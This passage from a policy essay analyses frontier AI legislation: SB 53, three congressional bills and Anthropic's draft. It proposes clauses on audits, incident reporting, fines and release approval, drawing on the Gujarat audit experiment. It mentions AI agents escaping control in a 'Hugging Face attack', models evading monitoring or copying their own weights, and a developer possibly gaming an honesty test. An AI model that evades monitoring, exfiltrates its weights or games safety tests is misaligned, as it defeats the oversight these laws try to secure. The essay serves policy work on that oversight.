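This is close to Murray Edelman's prediction that a symbolic law makes people go quiet. Californians have not gone quiet so far. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of the 2026 session, and the Attorney General has sued OpenAI. But the Hugging Face attack came between SB 53 and these actions, and it could have revived a concern that the law had begun to calm. A single year that included a major incident is a poor test of whether a law makes people complacent.

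### Evidence that could separate the two views

A later, stricter law fits both views. Reason Foundation warns that if companies' filings become a formality, legislators may turn to stricter measures. In that case, SB 53 would have led to a stronger law because it failed. Deciding between the views requires knowing why legislators acted and whether they would have acted sooner without the first law.

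The timing of reforms would help answer the first question. The oil spill law and the aircraft reform followed disasters, and the 1990 pollution reform followed new data. Researchers could collect many more first laws on new hazards, record when legislators tightened each one, and separate the changes that followed an accident from those that followed information the law had produced. If nearly all the changes followed accidents, the case for starting with weak laws would be much weaker. Comparing only American states' AI laws would not tell researchers much, because there are too few and the states copy each other.

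A survey experiment could test for false reassurance directly. Researchers would give half the participants an accurate description of SB 53, tell the other half nothing about it, and ask everyone whether they wanted stricter rules. If support is normally about 70 percent, they would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 65 percent. Lobbyists and committee chairs, however, might react differently from the voters surveyed.

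From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives. If legislators widened the reporting duty in response to them, in a year without a public disaster, that would be better evidence for the stepping-stone view than anything that has happened so far. But the reporting threshold is so high that the summaries might be nearly empty, and opponents of a stricter law could then cite them as proof that California doesn't need one.

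## Drafting choices that make symbolic compliance harder

Nobody yet knows whether weak first laws lead to strong ones, but legislators have to choose their wording now. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three frontier AI bills, and Anthropic had been circulating its own draft. All four would let the government stop a dangerous model, a power that SB 53 does not provide.

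*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional bills. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors have released an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The details of Anthropic's draft come from *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

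| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government can stop one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by withholding approval | Depends on how good the verifiers are |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Most measures start after 18 months |
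| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | If it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | Very high threshold, and overrides some state laws |

### A floor under the framework

SB 53 asks a developer only how it "approaches" ten topics, so general statements are enough. A stricter clause could specify the content:

*For each catastrophic risk, the framework shall state the test that would reveal a dangerous capability, the result that triggers safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. No commitment may be weaker than the third-strictest that large developers have published on the same point.*

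The second sentence is modeled on the 1990 pollutant standards, which made dirty plants match what the cleanest ones already achieved. Suppose five developers promise 6, 4, 4, 1 and 0 weeks of outside testing for biological risk. The third-strictest promise sets the floor at four weeks, and the last two developers have to raise theirs to match. But if one of the four-week developers cut its promise to one week, the floor would fall to one week. The clause therefore needs another sentence to prevent the floor from falling without the regulator's consent.

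SaferAI's scores suggest that a peer floor could draw on plenty of existing commitments, except on loss of control, where they were especially weak. Companies could also technically meet a four-week floor by giving one outside tester a slow connection for a month. Most of the burden would fall on the laggards, but the leaders would also have to keep up a practice that had turned out to be useless until the regulator retired it.

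### Who decides what the law covers

Hiring firms in New York City and funders of pathogen research could decide for themselves that a rule did not apply. A frontier AI law could give that decision to a public office:

*A developer shall notify the Office before any training run likely to exceed 10^25 operations. This Act applies to the resulting model unless the Office decides, in writing and with reasons, that it does not.*

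The word "unless" matters more than the choice of decision maker, because under this clause the model would stay covered if the regulator did nothing. EPA had the power to decide which pollutants section 112 covered, and for twenty years it mostly avoided using that power.

A computing threshold alone can only partly define which models a law should cover. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing for any developer above such a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because thresholds go out of date, the Office would need the power to add models that fall below them. The Office could also decide when an update counts as a new model, which would have settled the dispute over Google's Deep Think.

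A developer might train a model in stages and count the computing for each stage separately. The law should therefore require developers to add up all the computing used to make a model, including what went into any earlier version it was built from. For developers of harmless large models, the clause would mean some paperwork and perhaps a few weeks of uncertainty.

### Making promises harder to weaken

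A California developer can weaken its framework first and justify the change afterwards. A stricter law could reverse the order:

*A developer shall publish any weaker commitment, with its reasons and a comparison of the old and new text, 90 days before relying on it. The Office may reject a change that would materially increase catastrophic risk.*

The evidence for this remedy is thin. When Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause, it published its reasons, so outside researchers could examine and dispute them. That is useful, but the criticism did not restore the commitment, which only the Office's power to reject a change could do.

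Developers would probably respond by promising less, since promises that are hard to withdraw are risky to make. They might also present a weakened commitment as a clarification, as OpenAI arguably did with its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The remedy therefore works much better if the law also sets a minimum for what developers must promise. It also needs an exception for replacing a safeguard with a better one, or companies would have to wait three months to improve their security.

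### Reports before anyone is hurt

The Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold because nobody died or was injured. A better trigger would be the event itself:

*A developer shall report to the Office within 72 hours any event in which a model enters a computer system without authorisation, evades monitoring or copies its own weights, whether or not anyone suffers harm.*

This wording would have covered the attack, and probably many of the about 80 losses of control that OpenAI described to investigators. Anthropic's draft also has a 72-hour deadline, but it applies to evaluators who find an "imminent enumerated risk", as Bot Mutiny reports. If agents escaped for a weekend and did little damage, an evaluator might reasonably find nothing imminent to report.

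A company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, so a law that requires reporting should also require monitoring, with a duty like the one OpenAI has asked California to adopt. The law should also punish concealment, not the incident itself, or it will discourage companies from reporting. The main drawback is a large number of trivial reports. Developers could send minor events in a monthly log and save the 72-hour notice for events that affected another organisation or that the company could not quickly stop.

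### The Gujarat audit experiment

New York City and Illinois both let the audited firm choose and pay its auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Most of the plants were textile plants, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, so many auditors can't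 have taken all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

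Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
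| Particle readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so it is hard to attribute the result to better auditors joining the trial.

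A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

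Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution much. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in under a tenth of cases, compared with over 70 percent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have reduced pollution only as far as the penalties made worthwhile.

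The researchers tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The two-year trial also doesn't show whether plants would eventually have found a way to influence the engineers.

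### What an AI law could copy

A clause based on Gujarat might read:

*The Office shall assign an auditor to each large developer for three years and pay it from a levy on developers. A second team shall repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests without notice.*

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, standard instruments and a numerical limit for each pollutant. Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, few qualified auditors and little agreement on what to measure. If only three firms were suitable, choosing among them at random would add little, but a regulator could still choose the auditor and pay it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to understand a complicated client.

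An auditor's work is harder to repeat for AI, because nobody can measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate the way an engineer can measure smoke again ten days later. A second team could still rerun a test on the same version of a model, or recount the alarms in a monitoring log. If an auditor reports 50 such results and falsifies ten, repeating ten chosen at random has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one false result. If the auditor falsifies only the most important one, the chance is 20 percent. Random re-checks are therefore much better at catching frequent falsification than a single false result, so the second team should always repeat the tests that decided whether a model could be released.

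The experiment also casts doubt on some federal drafting. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators if the payment doesn't depend on the results, but a Gujarat plant could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER relied on verifiers licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Gujarat's auditors were also licensed. The same problem could affect the auditors that the White House has told frontier developers to hire by 31 December.

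SAFE AI avoids the payment problem by using government evaluators, though evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its assumptions. A developer could also slow down an assigned auditor by disputing every request for data, or offer the auditor's staff jobs later. Outside testers also create some risk of leaks, and the trade group NetChoice objected that the June draft's audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. Secure rooms can reduce that risk, but they can also make an auditor's work harder, as in Illinois.

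### Fines that grow with the company

The June draft set a flat penalty of $1 million per violation, the same as California's maximum. Europe's maximum of 3 percent of annual revenue is a much stronger deterrent for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it can be too low for a smaller one. A developer with $500 million in revenue would be fined at most $15 million, so if it saved $20 million by skipping its tests, it would gain more than it lost even if it were certain to be caught.

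The fine should therefore depend on the saving as well:

*The penalty for each violation may reach 3 percent of the corporate group's worldwide annual revenue, or five times what the developer saved by it, whichever is higher.*

A fine of five times what a company saves by not complying deters it whenever the chance of paying is above one in five. Evidence from Gujarat gives some support for large penalties, since the plants that cleaned up there were those that risked losing their power supply. The words "corporate group" stop a company from gaining by placing its models in a subsidiary with no revenue.

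Developers would fight a $300 million fine much harder than a $1 million one, and a regulator might hesitate to seek the larger fine. Large fines also give companies a reason to word their frameworks more vaguely. Raising SB 53's penalties without changing anything else could therefore make frameworks worse.

### Approval before release

California gets a developer's transparency report when the model comes out, too late to object. MONITOR would require approval first. In statutory form:

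*No developer may release a frontier model until the Office has reviewed the test results and approved the release in writing.*

The FAA had this power over the 737 MAX and approved the plane anyway, because it did not have an up-to-date account of MCAS. How well an approval requirement works depends on the regulator's information and its reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, warns that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

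A rule about releases also misses models that do damage in the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did. SAFE AI would require tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also let CAISI require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But some testing has to happen before anyone knows whether a model is safe to use, so the law would also need rules for the test environment.

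The standard for refusing approval matters as much as the power to refuse. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. If officials believed that a model had a 2 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within the next three years, the expected toll would be 200 deaths, but a court might well not call the risk imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. A high threshold does protect companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons, but requiring officials to publish their evidence and letting companies appeal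 quickly to a court could do the same at less risk.

The obvious drawback of a review is delay. If each week of delay costs the developer $5 million, a six-week review costs $30 million, and people who would have benefited from the model also have to wait.

### Liability for harm

The remedies so far all depend on somebody knowing what developers ought to do. Liability doesn't, because the developer pays for the damage and can work out for itself how to prevent it. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. One version might be:

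*A developer shall compensate third parties for harm that its model causes through an action the developer did not intend, whether or not the developer followed its framework.*

The last phrase stops a company from using its own paperwork as a defence, as employers did to win many of the discrimination cases that Lauren Edelman studied. The clause would also fit the Hugging Face attack, since the victim was an outsider and OpenAI says it did not intend the attack.

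Liability is weakest for the largest disasters because a developer can lose only what it has. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million, but a developer worth $20 billion has an expected loss of only $20 million. It would lose money by spending $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent twice that much expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, if an insurer would write the policy. Even the prospect of enormous losses did not make BP or Boeing take enough care to avoid an accident.

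A developer could also argue that a user, not the model, caused the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about the proposal it reviewed, which stated liability for severe harms as a single principle. Whether the rest of the regime had any force would depend largely on how that principle was turned into a standard courts can apply. Strict liability would burden smaller companies most, because they would pay more for insurance relative to their income and might avoid useful products that act on their own.

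### How one clause can undo the rest

The approval rule would be weaker with this sentence added: *If the Office has not decided within 60 days, the developer may release the model.* Developers could then release unreviewed models whenever the Office fell behind, even though the sentence looks like a reasonable protection against bureaucratic delay. If five developers each submitted a model every month, the Office would receive 60 a year. Three teams that each needed six weeks per review could finish only 26, so the other 34 would go on sale without review. A developer could improve its chances of avoiding review by submitting several versions of the same model to keep the teams busy.

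Under the opposite default, an agency can block a model by doing nothing and may never have to justify a refusal. A better clause would extend the deadline once, require the Office to publish its reasons, and then let the developer ask a court to order a decision. The model would stay off the market in the meantime.

The federal proposals show how much can depend on a clause about state law. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged that this clause made it worse than no bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte,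 2026) announced a successor in July. The Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the new bill, explained that it would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Those subjects, however, make up most of what the state frontier laws contain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

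Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, defends overriding state law, because companies find a patchwork of rules costly and confusing. Congress could meet much of that concern by standardising forms and definitions while leaving states free to demand more safety. If it does override state laws, it could at least wait until the federal duties are in force. Otherwise a bill with an 18-month delay, like SAFE AI's, could switch off the Illinois audit a year and a half before anything replaced it. (SAFE AI itself leaves stronger state laws alone, and its emergency orders would be available almost at once.)

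### Obsolete rules, gamed tests and missing staff

Critics argue, with good reason, that technology will overtake detailed rules. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, said that "freezing them in place won't work" and called for a competitive market of independent verifiers instead. Legislators can largely avoid freezing the rules by putting the duty in the statute and the specific tests in rules that the Office updates every year. A peer floor would also rise as leading developers improved. But competition between verifiers is risky, because competition for clients led Gujarat's auditors to produce cheap, false reports. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, which works for frequent harms but not for rare catastrophes.

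Companies will also learn to pass whatever tests the Office chooses, as xAI may have done with the honesty test in its own framework. Assessors can make the tests harder to game by keeping some secret, changing them often and following up on anything odd. But no drafting choice can fix the problem of a danger that no one has thought to test for.

Compliance costs are a greater burden for a small company than for OpenAI or Google. A revenue threshold and a levy that rises with revenue solve most of this problem, though a company just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there. Exempting small developers altogether would also exempt any very capable model one of them built, so the incident duty should cover every developer.

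The shortage of skilled officials is harder to fix, because governments struggle to match what AI companies pay. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, with only about five frontier laboratories to test, government testing could be faster to set up than a private assessment industry, and more independent. A levy could pay for it. Even with that money, building expertise takes time, so a regulator that needs 200 specialists on the day a law takes effect will not have them.

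### One SB 53 duty, redrafted

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A sentence saying that the company "considers external testing where appropriate" would probably do. A stricter version could combine several of the remedies:

*Before a large developer releases a frontier model, an assessor whom the Office has chosen shall test it for catastrophic risk for at least four weeks, with whatever access the assessor reasonably needs. The developer shall correct any serious fault the assessor finds and publish the results in enough detail for another assessor to repeat the tests.*

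The penalty would be 3 percent of revenue or five times the saving, whichever is higher.

A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue loses $20 million from a four-week delay and spends another $10 million correcting the faults that a thorough test reveals, so substantive compliance costs it $30 million. Under the enacted wording, its cheap alternative is to write the vague sentence. Under the redraft, it can't avoid the four weeks because the assessor would notice, so its cheapest option is to sit through the test while hiding the evidence that would reveal the faults.

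| | Enacted wording | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of symbolic compliance | $0.1m | $20m |
| Chance of being faulted | 5% | 10% |
| Penalty | $1m | $300m |
| Symbolic total | $0.15m | $50m |
| Cost of substantive compliance | $30m | $30m |
| Cheaper course | Symbolic | Substantive |

All these figures are invented, and 5 percent favors the enacted version, since the vague sentence may not break the law at all. Even without a fine, the new duty raises the cost of pretending from almost nothing to $20 million, two thirds of the amount needed to deter it. The fine has to cover only the remaining $10 million. SB 53's $1 million penalty wouldn't, so hiding the evidence would still be profitable.

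The redraft deters cheating less reliably than the table makes it appear. If courts imposed a tenth of the maximum fine, the symbolic total would be $23 million and the developer would do better to hide the faults. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, five times the $10 million it saved. At a 10 percent chance of being faulted, its symbolic total would be $25 million, so it too would do better to hide the faults. Honest compliance would be less expensive only if that chance exceeded 20 percent. Re-checking a random fifth of the tests would give about a 20 percent chance of catching a single hidden result.

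The redraft would also delay harmless models. A developer with six releases a year would lose $120 million to waiting, even if the assessor never found a fault. Exempting models that closely resemble one that has already passed would save most of that money, but the Office, not the developer, would have to decide which models are similar enough.
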